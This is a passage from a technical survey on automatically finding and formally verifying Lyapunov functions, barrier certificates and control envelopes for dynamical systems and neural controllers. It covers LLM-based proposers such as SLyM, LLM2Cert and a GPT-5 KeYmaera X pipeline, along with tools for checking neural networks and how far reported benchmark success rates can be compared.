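ẋ₁ = −x₁³ + x₁⁵x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂³ − x₁⁶,

and the template is V = c₀x₁² + c₁x₂² + c₂x₁x₂. At the state (1, 1), the two conditions are c₀ + c₁ + c₂ > 0 and −4c₁ − 2c₂ < 0. Other samples add more inequalities of this kind. An optimiser might return c₀ = 1.001, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0. This V decreases at every nonzero state where both variables are between −5 and 5, so samples from that box reveal nothing wrong. But it increases at (13, 10), so it doesn't prove stability on the whole plane.

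In fact, only c₀ = c₁ > 0 and c₂ = 0 work there, and a fit to samples is unlikely to hit these equalities exactly. Algebra gives them directly. Far from the origin, the terms of degree seven dominate the rate of change:

2(c₀ − c₁)x₁⁶x₂ − c₂x₁⁷ + c₂x₁⁵x₂².

This expression changes sign when both variables do, so V increases somewhere unless the expression is zero everywhere. Liu and Fitzsimmons apply rules like this one to the template before fitting, which also leaves fewer coefficients to find.

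Counterexamples can be enough to find valid coefficients if these are not confined to such a thin set. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) alternate between a convex fit and a check over the whole region in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*. Each counterexample adds an inequality that excludes the current candidate. The next candidate comes from near the middle of the remaining coefficients, so that each new inequality removes a substantial part of them. They prove that the loop finds a Lyapunov function after finitely many steps if the valid coefficients fill some volume. In the example above, the valid coefficients form only a line in three-dimensional space, so a guarantee of this kind wouldn't apply.

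### Polynomial templates and their limits

With older tools, people fix the form in advance, usually as all polynomials up to a certain degree. *Data-driven discovery of polynomial ODEs with provably bounded solutions* (2026) describes the standard sum-of-squares recipe. It starts with an even degree, because a polynomial of odd degree can't grow in every direction, and then replaces each inequality with a sum-of-squares condition. SOSTOOLS is a widely used toolbox for this.

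A fixed template must include every term that might be useful. A polynomial of degree 6 in ten variables has 8,008 coefficients, although the certificate may need only ten. An SMT solver can search for exact coefficients instead, but Liu and Fitzsimmons found that this can become slow with more than three unknowns. Cao and colleagues tried an older tool that uses Z3 to find polynomial certificates, giving it 40 minutes for each of the eight systems it supported. It solved none of them, while LLM2Cert solved all eight.

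Some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. One is ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y, for which Abate and colleagues had trained a certificate network on a disc of radius 100. Starting from (1, 10), x rises to about 810 before it falls, and from (1, 20) it rises to about 8.9 million. For V = x² + by² to be lower at these peaks than at the start, b must exceed about 6,600 for the first trajectory and about 200 billion for the second. Higher powers of y also fail once y starts large enough, because the peak grows exponentially with the starting value of y, which is faster than any polynomial.

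A logarithm solves the problem. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, give the Lyapunov function V = log(1 + x²) + y², whose rate of change is

−2(x²(1 − y + y²) + y²)/(1 + x²).

This is negative away from the origin because 1 − y + y² is always at least 3/4. They also prove that no ratio of two polynomials works for this system.

This limit matters less on a bounded region. On the disc of radius 100, x² + 2500y² was enough. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) cites a theorem by Peet that polynomial systems have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions if they converge exponentially fast near the target. The assumption is necessary because *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) describes a stable system of degree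 seven with no polynomial Lyapunov function even close to the target.

Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, found a simpler example in which every term has degree three. In terms of the distance r from the target and the angle θ, it is

ṙ = r³(5 cos 2θ − 1), θ̇ = r².

The state circles the target. Its distance from the target grows about 34-fold during part of each turn but shrinks by a factor of more than 500 over the full turn. V must fall even while the distance grows, so it must depend strongly on the angle. The function r² exp(−5 sin 2θ) does this, and its rate of change is −2r² times its value. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that no polynomial of any degree varies steeply enough with the angle. They found the system with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and formalised the proof in Lean.

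### Models that write whole expressions

Other researchers had a model write the numbers as well as choose the form. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained a transformer to translate a system's equations into a Lyapunov function. They generated the training data by starting with random Lyapunov functions and working backwards to systems, a method that Ren and Zhao later used in a simpler form for barrier certificates. Alfarano and colleagues also multiplied each component of the reversed gradient by a random nonnegative function to make the systems more varied.

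For example, if V = x₁² + x₂⁴, the reversed gradient is (−2x₁, −4x₂³). Multiplying its components by x₂² and 1, and then adding the vector (4x₁x₂³, −2x₁²), which is perpendicular to the gradient, gives the system ẋ₁ = −2x₁x₂² + 4x₁x₂³, ẋ₂ = −4x₂³ − 2x₁². V changes at the rate −4x₁²x₂² − 16x₂⁶, which is never positive. A program then simplifies the equations to hide how they were built. Otherwise the transformer might learn to read V off the equations, which would not work for systems that arise in other ways.

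The transformer solved 99% of new systems generated backwards. With 50 guesses per system, it found a Lyapunov function for 73% of random polynomial systems that a sum-of-squares solver had solved. Adding 300 solver-generated examples to the million training examples raised this to 83%, even though the 300 came from an easier problem in which V may also be zero away from the target. The transformer had therefore learned more than how to reverse the construction, but the backward examples alone had not prepared it for some of the random systems.

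The best model found Lyapunov functions for 11.8% of about 65,000 random polynomial systems with two or three equations, compared with 1.1% for a sum-of-squares tool. Nobody knows how many of these systems are stable, so 11.8% could be a small or a large share of those that can be solved. The checkers also missed some valid answers. With a ten-minute limit, the SMT solver timed out on 17% of Lyapunov functions known to be correct.

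If all 50 guesses fail, the transformer cannot learn from the failures. In *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead train a new transformer for each system by reinforcement learning. The transformer generates a batch of expressions, which a genetic algorithm mutates and recombines. An optimiser searches for states where the expressions violate the Lyapunov conditions, and expressions with smaller violations get higher rewards. The reinforcement step uses only the best expressions in the batch, because one valid function is enough. Finally, dReal checks the best expression everywhere except in a small ball around the target.

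This method found what Zou and colleagues believe are the first analytic Lyapunov functions for a four-dimensional model of a power grid that loses energy in its transmission lines. One of them contains a term that no polynomial template includes, the square of ω₂ − sin δ₁ + sin δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are angles and ω₂ is a frequency.

The method can also take a long time to find a simple function. For a ten-dimensional polynomial system, it took about 18 hours to find the sum of the squares of the ten variables, which a quadratic template already contains, and only three of five runs succeeded. The model can use state variables, addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines and cosines, but no constants, so it has to build 9x₁² from something like (x₁ + x₁ + x₁)². When Cao and colleagues ran the method on seven systems, it verified one under its own conditions and none under strict ones. LLM2Cert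 verified five of the seven.

### SLyM, step by step

*SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) combines a learned choice of terms with a convex fit. Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, small by current standards, proposes the terms. SLyM handles each system as follows.

1. The language model reads the equations and writes up to 50 sets of terms, with at most ten terms in each. The terms can contain products and powers of the state variables, exponentials, sines and cosines.
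2. An optimiser fits the coefficients of each set at up to 2,000 sampled states. It aims for V to be at least 0.01|x|² and to fall at a rate of at least 0.01|x|², where |x| is the distance from the target, and it penalises any shortfall. Without this margin, V = 0 would be a perfect fit. The coefficients must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise the optimiser could reach the margin by scaling V up.
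3. A program rounds the coefficients and checks the Lyapunov conditions over the whole region.
4. If no candidate passes, a local search starts from up to eight of the most promising sets. It adds, removes or swaps one term at a time, refits the coefficients and keeps a change only if the fit improves.

The model was first trained on 30,000 examples, each pairing a system with a known Lyapunov function whose coefficients had been removed. Fu and colleagues then ran the model on new systems and collected 820 term sets that local search had found where the model had failed. They added ten copies of each to the training data and continued training. All of this took 7.4 hours on one consumer graphics card.

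One of their examples shows how the right terms depend on the dynamics:

ẋ₁ = −7x₁ − x₂²exp(x₁ + x₂), ẋ₂ = −6x₁²x₂³ + 5x₂exp(x₂)sin x₁.

Where x₁ = 0, the second equation gives ẋ₂ = 0, while x₁ falls at the rate x₂²exp(x₂). V can therefore decrease there only if it contains a term that combines the two variables. SLyM's answer is

V = 90x₁² + x₂²(75exp(2x₁) + 36exp(x₁) + 20),

which decreases on that line at the rate 186x₂⁴exp(x₂). Its exponentials resemble those in the dynamics.

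### Results and ablations

Fu and colleagues tested SLyM on 109 systems from the control literature and 600 synthetic ones, giving every method 300 seconds per system. SLyM found an accepted Lyapunov function for 92 of the 109, compared with 68 for SOSTOOLS. It solved 326 of the synthetic systems, compared with 174 for SOSTOOLS, 141 for the symbolic transformer and 72 for Fossil, the tool that trains certificate networks. Some of the accepted functions passed numerical screening but have no formal proof.

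Much of SLyM's lead over SOSTOOLS on the synthetic systems comes from 200 non-polynomial systems that SOSTOOLS can't handle. SLyM solved 108 of these. On the 400 polynomial systems, its lead is much smaller, 218 to 174, but still notable because sum-of-squares methods were designed for such systems.

The ablations show how much it helps to leave the numbers to an optimiser. Every proposer in the table had 50 attempts per system.

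| Proposer | Synthetic, whole function | Synthetic, terms only | Literature, whole function | Literature, terms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, no fine-tuning | 64 | 126 | 47 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, first training stage | 153 | 297 | 73 | 85 |
| Symbolic transformer | 141 | 263 | 41 | 59 |

The last row gives the clearest comparison because the model is unchanged. Fu and colleagues kept the terms from the transformer's expressions and refitted the coefficients, which solved 122 more synthetic systems. For those systems, the transformer had found a suitable form but the wrong coefficients. The fine-tuned Qwen models are harder to compare because one was trained to write whole functions and the other to write only terms.

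Fine-tuning raised the terms-only result from 126 to 297 on the synthetic systems, but only from 78 to 85 on the literature systems. The training data resemble the synthetic systems, and the model may already have learned many constructions from textbooks before fine-tuning. The literature result doesn't seem to depend on recognising equations exactly as published. In a separate test, SLyM solved 91 systems at baseline, 91 after Fu and colleagues reordered the variables, and 90 after they also rescaled them.

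The second training stage and local search add less. The first-stage model solved 297 synthetic systems and the complete method solved 326, 21 of them directly through local search. If the 297 was measured without local search, retraining on what the search found added only about eight systems. Repeated proposals also matter less than in BarrierBench. SLyM solved 276 systems with a single proposal each, followed by fitting and local search, and using more than 25 proposals brought almost no further gain.

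A model that chooses terms from a library can only propose functions that the library can express. SLyM's library has no logarithms or fractions, so it can't express log(1 + x²) + y². In 2026, Liu and Fitzsimmons found a degree-three system and proved that it has no *analytic* strict Lyapunov function, even close to the target. An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point. Every function SLyM can build is analytic, so more proposals or training wouldn't help it find a strict Lyapunov function for this system.

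### What a neural controller would change

Fitting coefficients would work much as before if the dynamics contained a ReLU network. The optimiser needs only the rate of change or the next state at each sample, which a program can compute by running the network. The conditions stay linear in the coefficients, however many neurons the controller has.

Choosing the template's terms would be much harder for a neural controller. SLyM's proposer and local search both draw on exponentials and sines in the equations, but a ReLU network is mostly a long list of weights. Even a readable network may not reveal the useful terms. In the running example, the flattened certificate min(|x|, 5) − 4 fits the template c₁|x| + c₂ReLU(|x| − 5) + c₃, with coefficients 1, −1 and −4. The bend can't lie beyond 5, where the state's growth overtakes the controller's limited push. The controller's neurons switch at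 1.25 and −1.25, so a model would have to reason about the closed loop to find a suitable bend.

The final check would also need the tools for neural networks. A short formula for V adds no neurons, but its rate of change or its value at the next state depends on the controller's output, so the checker has to split cases or propagate bounds through the network. Chen and colleagues did this for a ReLU controller of a system with piecewise-linear dynamics, using mixed-integer optimisation, which can represent whether each neuron is on or off by a variable that is 0 or 1. Their learner fits the coefficients, but people choose the family of candidate functions in advance.

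## Can language models supply lemmas and proofs that carry over to a trained network?

LLM2Cert's language model wrote short Lean proofs of single inequalities. Some safety arguments need much longer proofs because they concern a *hybrid system*, which is governed by both a program and differential equations. For example, a train's software sets its acceleration several times per second, and the train moves according to physics in between. Language models have written complete safety proofs for a few hybrid systems, none of which has a neural controller. Separate research has shown how to extend such a proof to a neural controller using a *control envelope*, a formula that describes which actions are provably safe in each state.

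### Proofs about programs that contain differential equations

*Differential dynamic logic* describes a hybrid system as a program whose steps can include following a differential equation for some time. KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for this logic. A user can write the whole proof as a *proof script*, a list of proof rules with their parameters, which KeYmaera X replays. The replay fails at the first rule that doesn't apply.

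Most of these proofs need two kinds of invariant. A loop invariant stays true through the repeated program steps, as it does in a C program. A *differential invariant* stays true while the system follows a differential equation, and its proof uses only rates of change, without solving the equation.

One of the test cases from Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, is a chemical reactor. The reaction uses up a substance and heats the reactor, and a controller switches it on and off. Suppose that each unit of the substance raises the temperature by 2 degrees. If A is the remaining amount and T the temperature, then

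Ȧ = −r, Ṫ = 2r,

where r depends on the temperature and on how much of each reactant is left. The equations are hard to solve, but T + 2A changes at the rate 2r − 2r = 0. If the reactor starts at 50 degrees with 10 units of the substance, T + 2A is always 70, and since A can't be negative, the temperature never exceeds 70. Switching the reaction off sets r to 0, which doesn't change T + 2A either. The same statement is therefore a loop invariant too.

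*Differential game logic* extends the logic to systems with an opponent. Two players, Angel and Demon, make the choices that the program leaves open. Angel usually stands for the controller and Demon for everything the controller can't influence. The theorem is that Angel can reach her goal whatever Demon does.

### A language model writes the proof script

Kabra and colleagues built a pipeline in which GPT-5, a model from 2025, writes scripts for KeYmaera X.

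1. The model reads the theorem and describes which player controls which choices, what modes the system has and how the game tends to unfold.
2. It writes a proof script, with the help of a guide to KeYmaera X's script language.
3. KeYmaera X runs the script. If the script completes the proof, the pipeline stops.
4. Otherwise, the model reads the output and writes a summary of the current proof state, what it has learned so far and what to try next.
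5. The model writes a new script based on this summary and the pipeline returns to step 3.

They tested it on five problems that they had designed to be hard. KeYmaera X's own automation solved none. The model solved all five when it received summaries, and two when it instead received a list of all its earlier scripts and their results.

Less detailed feedback worked better here, whereas in LLM2Cert more detail led to more successful repairs. This may be because LLM2Cert allowed at most six rounds of proof writing per obligation, while these problems took between 80 and 233 model calls each, spread over eight runs. A full record of that many failures is long, and most of it doesn't help with the next attempt.

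Each problem had two sets of four parallel runs. Each set stopped at its first proof or after 12 dollars of model calls, so the limit was 24 dollars per problem. The costs in the table are totals for both sets.

| Problem | Proof with summaries | Proof with full history | Control envelope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | yes, $5.70 | yes | yes, $0.70 |
| Two coupled oscillators | yes, $8.80 | yes | yes, $0.70 |
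| Train with air brakes | yes, $12.20 | no | yes, $5.50 |
| Coolant system of a nuclear plant | yes, $12.70 | no | no, spent the full $10 |
| Predators and prey | yes, $15.60 | no | yes, $2.80 |

Four problems were proved in both sets of runs. The first set used up its budget on the predator-prey problem without finding a proof, but the second set found one. For comparison, Kabra and colleagues mention that a human expert needed three days for the coolant proof.

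### The predator-prey proof

In this problem, a forest department has to keep the numbers of prey, x, and predators, y, above fixed minimums. Between its interventions the populations follow

ẋ = x(a − by), ẏ = y(dx − g),

with positive constants a, b, d and g. The department (Angel) can add animals but not remove them. Demon decides how long each interval lasts and how many there are. The proof has to cover all values of the constants that meet the theorem's assumptions, and intervals of any length.

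Angel can win by using the equilibrium. If x = g/d and y = a/b, both rates of change are zero, and the populations stay where they are for as long as Demon likes. Suppose the equilibrium is 100 prey and 20 predators. If the forest starts with 80 prey and 15 predators, the department adds 20 prey and 5 predators, and the populations stay constant after that.

GPT-5's 49-line script first states the loop invariant that each population is at least its minimum and at most its equilibrium value. The upper limit is necessary because the department couldn't correct a surplus. The script then gives the number of animals to add, g/d − x prey and a/b − y predators, and Z3 confirms from the invariant that neither number is negative.

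Next, the script has to prove that the populations stay at the equilibrium. The usual rule for differential invariants doesn't work directly. To prove that x = g/d is preserved, it requires the rate of change of x to be zero in every state, much like the "never increases" condition for barrier certificates. But that rate, x(a − by), is zero only if y = a/b or there are no prey. The script therefore uses a less common rule, the *differential radical invariant*, which lets the proof assume both x = g/d and y = a/b when checking the rates. Both rates are then zero.

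Checking only the first rate of change would be unsound in general, as the earlier example with B(x) = x³ showed. The rule therefore also checks the rate at which that rate changes, and so on up to an order it computes from the equations. In that example the third rate is 6, so the rule would reject the claim that x³ stays at 0.

The last steps use the theorem's assumption that the equilibrium is at or above the minimums to show that the goal and the loop invariant hold after each interval.

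The model had to invent less than it might seem. The assumption that g/d and a/b are at or above the minimums already points to the equilibrium. In the reactor problem, one of the two cases in the theorem's starting condition is a general form of the invariant, T + 2A ≤ T_max. In both problems, much of the difficulty was in turning a fairly visible idea into rules that KeYmaera X accepts.

### From a proof to a control envelope

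An engineer training a controller needs a list of all the safe actions, which a proof that Angel can win doesn't provide. Kabra and colleagues therefore also used the language model to synthesise control envelopes.

The method works backwards from the end of the game. At each step, it looks for a condition under which Angel can still win from there. A program can calculate this condition for ordinary assignments. For loops, differential equations and free choices, the language model proposes a condition, and Z3 or KeYmaera X checks it. These conditions are lemmas, each supporting the one before it. When a check fails, the model assesses whether the lemma is probably true but hard to prove, or whether an earlier proposal was wrong. It can call the proof pipeline for a lemma that is probably true, and it goes back to replace a wrong proposal.

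The method found envelopes for four of the five problems, with up to four runs and 10 dollars each. It found envelopes for two when it ran without the proof pipeline and the ability to choose where to backtrack. An earlier tool without a language model found none, although Kabra and colleagues think it could succeed with heuristics written for each problem.

The theorems in this task omit some of their original assumptions, so the model had to work out when a strategy is possible. But the instructions also described the desired solution in plain language. The model was told to bring the predator-prey system to its equilibrium as soon as possible and to keep the two oscillators in antiphase. In antiphase, the oscillators' positions always add up to zero, which is below any positive limit. The model therefore had to formalise a strategy more than discover one.

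### Reducing closed-loop safety to a question about the network

The running example shows how an envelope can help with a neural controller. The push u has to lie between −1 and 1, and the aim is to stay within |x| ≤ 4. The next state, 1.2x + u, does so exactly when

−4 − 1.2x ≤ u ≤ 4 − 1.2x.

This envelope allows every push when |x| ≤ 2.5. It requires u ≤ 0.4 at x = 3 and u ≤ −0.8 at x = 4.

The envelope doesn't depend on any particular controller, so to verify the network, it's enough to check that its output stays within these limits for every x with |x| ≤ 4. For |x| ≤ 1.25, every push is allowed. For x from 1.25 to 4, the output is −1, and the upper limit is never below −0.8. Negative states mirror positive ones, so the network stays inside the envelope and the loop is safe. Retraining the network requires repeating only this last check.

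An envelope can also show that no permitted controller can keep the state within a candidate invariant. For |x| ≤ 5.5, the envelope would require u ≤ −1.1 at x = 5.5, but u cannot go below −1, so retraining the network wouldn't help.

In this example the envelope only rearranges the invariance condition. The approach saves much more work when the dynamics are a differential equation, because the proof of the envelope already covers all motion between two control decisions, so the network verifier needs only the network and the formula.

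Teuber and colleagues proved the general result. Suppose a proof uses a loop invariant to show that a system is safe under a control envelope. If the network's output lies in the envelope in every state that satisfies the invariant, then the system with the network as its controller is safe for all time. The argument is again by induction. In each of these states, the network outputs an action that the envelope permits, and the existing proof covers every permitted action.

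The converse doesn't hold. If a network in the running example pushed with only −0.7 at x = 4, the next state would be 4.1, so the network would have left the envelope. But if it then pushed with −1 at 4.1, the state would return to 3.92, so the loop may well be safe.

### Cruise control and collision avoidance

In the cruise-control example from Teuber and colleagues, a car approaches another car that drives at constant speed. The controller makes a decision at least every 0.1 seconds and can brake at a rate of up to 100 in the model's units. With gap p and closing speed v, the invariant is

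p > 0 and p ≥ v²/200.

v²/200 is the distance the car needs to cancel its closing speed under full braking. The envelope always allows full braking, and it allows any other action only if the invariant will still hold when the next decision is due. For example, with a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, the car needs 3.125. Coasting for 0.1 seconds would shrink the gap to 2.5, which is too little, so the envelope excludes coasting and the car has to brake at a rate of about 22 or more.

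Existing network verifiers can't check this directly, because they accept only linear conditions in a fixed format, while the envelope contains squared terms and combines conditions with both "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues' method, Mosaic, divides the input space into regions, encloses the nonlinear conditions between linear ones, and passes the resulting queries to an ordinary network verifier. A violation the verifier finds may result only from this linear approximation. But a ReLU network is linear in a region around any such violation, so an SMT solver can check the original conditions there, with only the network's inputs as unknowns.

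Teuber and colleagues' tool N³V implements this for ReLU networks. On cruise-control networks with two or four layers of 64 neurons, it took between 47 seconds and 5 minutes. It found that the larger network chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs. One unsafe input was near a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, and a simulated car that passed through this area crashed. The researchers then retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where N³V had found violations. N³V proved the retrained network safe except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake would have to take over.

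Four reachability tools were also tried on 0.009% of the states. Only one proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds. N³V took about two minutes to analyse the retrained network over the full range of states, and its guarantee has no time limit.

A harder test involved networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each has six layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advice determines which network is used. Researchers had already proved an envelope for this problem. Rewriting the query in the usual way could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, but Mosaic needed about 19,000. For encounters with an aircraft in level flight, N³V proved two of the eight networks safe, those for the previous advice "do not climb" and "do not descend", in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of violations each. In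 one case, the network advises a climbing pilot to descend, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

The two proofs do not cover situations in which the network gives no warning. When Teuber and colleagues looked at aircraft that were not in level flight, they found violations for these two networks as well.

### Splitting the proof without an envelope

Zhou and Tripakis also separate the network from its environment, but they connect the two with a lemma about what the network does rather than an envelope describing what any controller may do.

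If the bounds on the network's output were as tight as possible, the algorithm would find a bridge for |x| ≤ 4 in the running example as follows. The lemma that the output lies between −1 and 1 was too weak, so the algorithm cuts the range of x in half. For x between 0 and 4, the output lies between −1 and 0, but a push of 0 at x = 4 would still lead to 4.8, which is outside the range, so the algorithm cuts again. For x between 0 and 2, the next state is at most 2.4. For x between 2 and 4, the output is always −1 and the next state is at most 3.8. The same happens on the negative side, so four pieces are enough. Bound propagation computes the output ranges from the network alone, and Z3 then checks the next states using only those ranges and the dynamics.

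The algorithm can also refute a candidate. The set is not invariant if, for some piece, every output in the computed range would take every state in that piece outside the set.

Zhou and Tripakis tested this on controllers that steer an object through a two-dimensional maze, with and without random-looking variation in how far it moves. The 18 networks had two layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons each. The algorithm proved the invariant for 17 networks and refuted it for one, always in under six seconds. When they gave Z3 the whole problem at once, Z3 reached the one-hour limit for every network with 64 or more neurons per layer.

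Network size mattered surprisingly little. In the version without variation, the network with 1,024 neurons per layer needed 38 splits and the one with 512 needed 60. The number of state variables is likely to matter more, since each split cuts a box in half along every dimension. The maze has only two state variables, and each is updated by a single addition. The proofs show only that the object stays in the safe area, not that it reaches its goal.

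A person chose the candidate invariant, a rectangle, for all 18 networks. Zhou and Tripakis list generating candidates automatically as future work, and a language model could try to do this. The model wouldn't need to read the network's weights to suggest a rectangle, and checking the rectangle takes seconds.

### Putting the network into the proof assistant

Both methods combine results from several tools, and errors can arise when work passes from one tool to another. For example, an engineer might train a network in one program and export it to another format for the verifier. If the export changes how the network computes some operation, the proof is about a different network from the one in the vehicle.

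In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) address this by defining the network in Lean and using that same definition to run it, compute its gradients and bound its outputs. An outside verifier can still do the difficult search, but a Lean program recomputes or checks the verifier's bounds. For some operations, they have also proved in Lean that these bounds are correct. LeanDojo's software documentation, *Verification*, confirms that the soundness theorems cover only a supported fragment.

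Checking in Lean currently proves less than an outside verifier does. On 30 robustness problems for a network that recognises handwritten digits, bound propagation in Lean proved 6 and an outside verifier proved 13. Lean's kernel has not fully verified even those 6 results, because the program used ordinary floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic the kernel can't check.

George and colleagues also applied TorchLean to neural controllers, following the two-stage method for Lyapunov functions from Li and colleagues. They ran part of the second stage, the search for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions, in both Python and TorchLean. Python took about 0.015 seconds, while TorchLean, which followed an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, took about 20 minutes. TorchLean also bounded the training loss over a small box of inputs, but the upper bound was 0.19. A positive bound doesn't rule out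 violations, so this isn't a stability proof.

TorchLean could eventually contain the proof that a network stays inside an envelope. But Kabra and colleagues prove their envelopes in KeYmaera X, which uses a different logic, so someone would still have to connect the two proofs.

### The untested link

None of these papers checks a trained network against an envelope produced by a language model. Kabra and colleagues use a language model to produce envelopes, while Teuber and colleagues check trained networks against envelopes that people had written and proved. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* sketches a framework that would combine envelope synthesis, theorem proving and network verification, and would reward the network during training for keeping a safe distance from the edge of the envelope. The framework includes no language model, and Mitsch reports no experiments.

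Joining the two halves may take more than connecting the software, because a correct envelope can be useless for a trained network if it leaves no room for small errors. The predator-prey envelope requires the department to reach the equilibrium exactly, so a network that missed by a hundredth of an animal would violate it. The populations would then circle the equilibrium, perhaps safely, but the proof wouldn't cover this.

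The oscillator envelope has the same problem, and its controller acts only once, to set the starting positions. In the reactor problem, Demon controls the switch, so the proof covers every pattern of switching, and a neural network could operate the switch without further checks.

That leaves the train as the best first test. Its controller repeatedly chooses from a range of accelerations, and the requirement that the train can still stop in time resembles the cruise-control envelope, which N³V has already handled. The synthesised envelope leaves constants such as the braking rate as symbols, so someone would have to choose numbers for them and convert the envelope into a formula about the state and the chosen acceleration. They could then train a network to drive the train and run the check.

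## How far can the reported success rates be trusted and compared?

BarrierBench's framework solved 90% of its systems, SLyM solved 84% of those it took from the literature, and LLM2Cert solved 77%. The table lists these rates alongside the result of the basic method that Mandal and colleagues tried on a neural controller for spacecraft docking.

| Result | What counted as success | Controllers | Dimensions | Proposer | Limit | Check |
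|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarrierBench, 90 of 100 systems | Barrier certificate | Formula written by the model, or none | 1 to 8 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 candidates | SMT, partly on approximated dynamics |
| BarrierBench, 46 of 100 systems | Barrier certificate | Formula written by the model, or none | 1 to 8 | GPT-4o | 25 candidates | SMT, partly on approximated dynamics |
| LLM2Cert, 81 of 105 systems | Certificate for safety, stability, an invariant set or a region of attraction | Formula, given or written by the model, or none | 1 to at least 10 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 minutes, 5 candidates | SMT or Lean proof of every exact obligation |
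| SLyM, 92 of 109 literature systems | Lyapunov function | None | not reported | Qwen3.5-2B, fine-tuned | 5 minutes | Formal or numerical |
| SLyM, 326 of 600 synthetic systems | Lyapunov function | None | 2 to 5 | Qwen3.5-2B, fine-tuned | 5 minutes | Formal or numerical |
| Spacecraft docking, 1 of 25 runs | Certificate for safety and docking | Neural, retrained with the certificate | 4 | Certificate network | 12 hours | Exact network verifier |

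Ranking these rows would be misleading. Cao and colleagues also ran LLM2Cert with SMT solvers as its only checkers, which they describe as BarrierBench's set-up. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it verified 57 of 105 systems (54%), far below the rate BarrierBench reports for Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model. LLM2Cert probably scored lower because its systems were harder, its conditions stricter and its attempts fewer.

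### Success means different things

SLyM accepts a Lyapunov function that never increases, which proves stability. Most stability tasks in DynaCertBench, the benchmark that Cao and colleagues built for LLM2Cert, require the function to decrease everywhere except at the target, which proves asymptotic stability. For a pendulum without friction, the energy passes the weaker test but not the stronger one, because the pendulum swings forever.

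A count of solved systems also doesn't reflect how large the certified regions are. In 13 of DynaCertBench's tasks, the goal is to find any nonempty invariant set that avoids the unsafe states, and LLM2Cert verified 7 of them. For the running example, |x| ≤ 0.1 would count as a full success, although the loop stays safe when started anywhere in a region 50 times as wide. Methods that try to certify as large a region as possible, such as the one based on Zubov's theorem, attempt a harder task but get no credit for it in such a count.

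### Relaxed conditions and the strict recheck

Many published results leave out a region around the target, and this region isn't always small. For one pendulum in DynaCertBench, the original check left out every state within 0.4 of the target, including angles of up to 23 degrees.

Cao and colleagues tested how much such exceptions matter. They ran five earlier tools, each on the DynaCertBench systems it supports, with the same 40-minute limit as LLM2Cert. They first counted successes by each tool's own rules and then rechecked the certificates under the exact conditions.

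| Tool | Systems supported | Verified by its own rules | Passed the strict recheck | Verified by LLM2Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for polynomials with Z3 | 8 | 0 | – | 8 |
| Fossil 2.0, certificate networks | 49 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| Certificate networks with linear bounds | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning over expressions | 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| SynNLF, polynomial networks with sums of squares | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
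| At least one of the five | 51 | 19 | 11 | 40 |

Eight of the 19 successes were not confirmed when checked. For four certificates, three from Fossil and one from the reinforcement learning method, the check returned δ-sat, which does not establish whether a certificate is valid. The other four came from SynNLF, which relies on a floating-point solver.

These eight certificates may still be correct. The recheck used the same kind of checker as the original tool and rejected any certificate that got δ-sat without trying another method. LLM2Cert also got δ-sat for eight obligations in its successful runs, but it passed them to Lean, which proved all eight. Lean might also have verified some of the rejected certificates.

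A relaxed check can accept a valid certificate, as one of BarrierBench's published certificates shows. The certificate is B = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² − 4, for the four-dimensional system whose controller cancels most of a sine term. According to Cao and colleagues, the original check used a Taylor approximation, but the certificate also holds for the exact system. The controller leaves −0.15 sin x₁ in the equation for x₂. Because |sin x₁| ≤ |x₁|, this term can raise B at a rate of at most 0.3|x₁x₂|, which is at most 0.6 on the boundary B = 0. The other terms lower B there at a rate of at least 21.

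LLM2Cert's lead doesn't depend on the strict rules, since it verified 40 of the 51 systems and the earlier tools verified only 19 between them, even by their own rules. LLM2Cert verified 23 systems that none of the earlier tools did and missed two that at least one of them verified.

The earlier tools may be capable of more than these runs suggest, though. DynaCertBench includes 17 systems from two papers on Fossil, and according to the benchmark's notes, dReal or Z3 verified each of them in those papers. Fossil verified only eight systems in total in the new runs, so it apparently failed on at least nine that it had solved before. Network size or other settings could explain this. The time limit alone may explain the reinforcement learning method's results, because Zou and colleagues needed about 18 hours for one of their own systems.

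### Accepted without a proof

Fu and colleagues judge every method in their comparison with the same combination of interval and SMT checks, dense sampling, a search for violations and a separate routine near the target. Their counts include functions that passed only the numerical parts, and they don't report how many. The comparison between SLyM and its competitors is still informative because the test is the same for all of them. But SLyM's 92 accepted functions can't be compared with LLM2Cert's 81 verified certificates, because every obligation for those certificates was proved.

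Sampling can show that violations are rare but cannot rule them out. If 100,000 random states show no violation, one can be 95% confident that violating states make up less than about 0.003% of the region, but a trajectory may still pass through any that exist.

### Baselines that share the method's advantages

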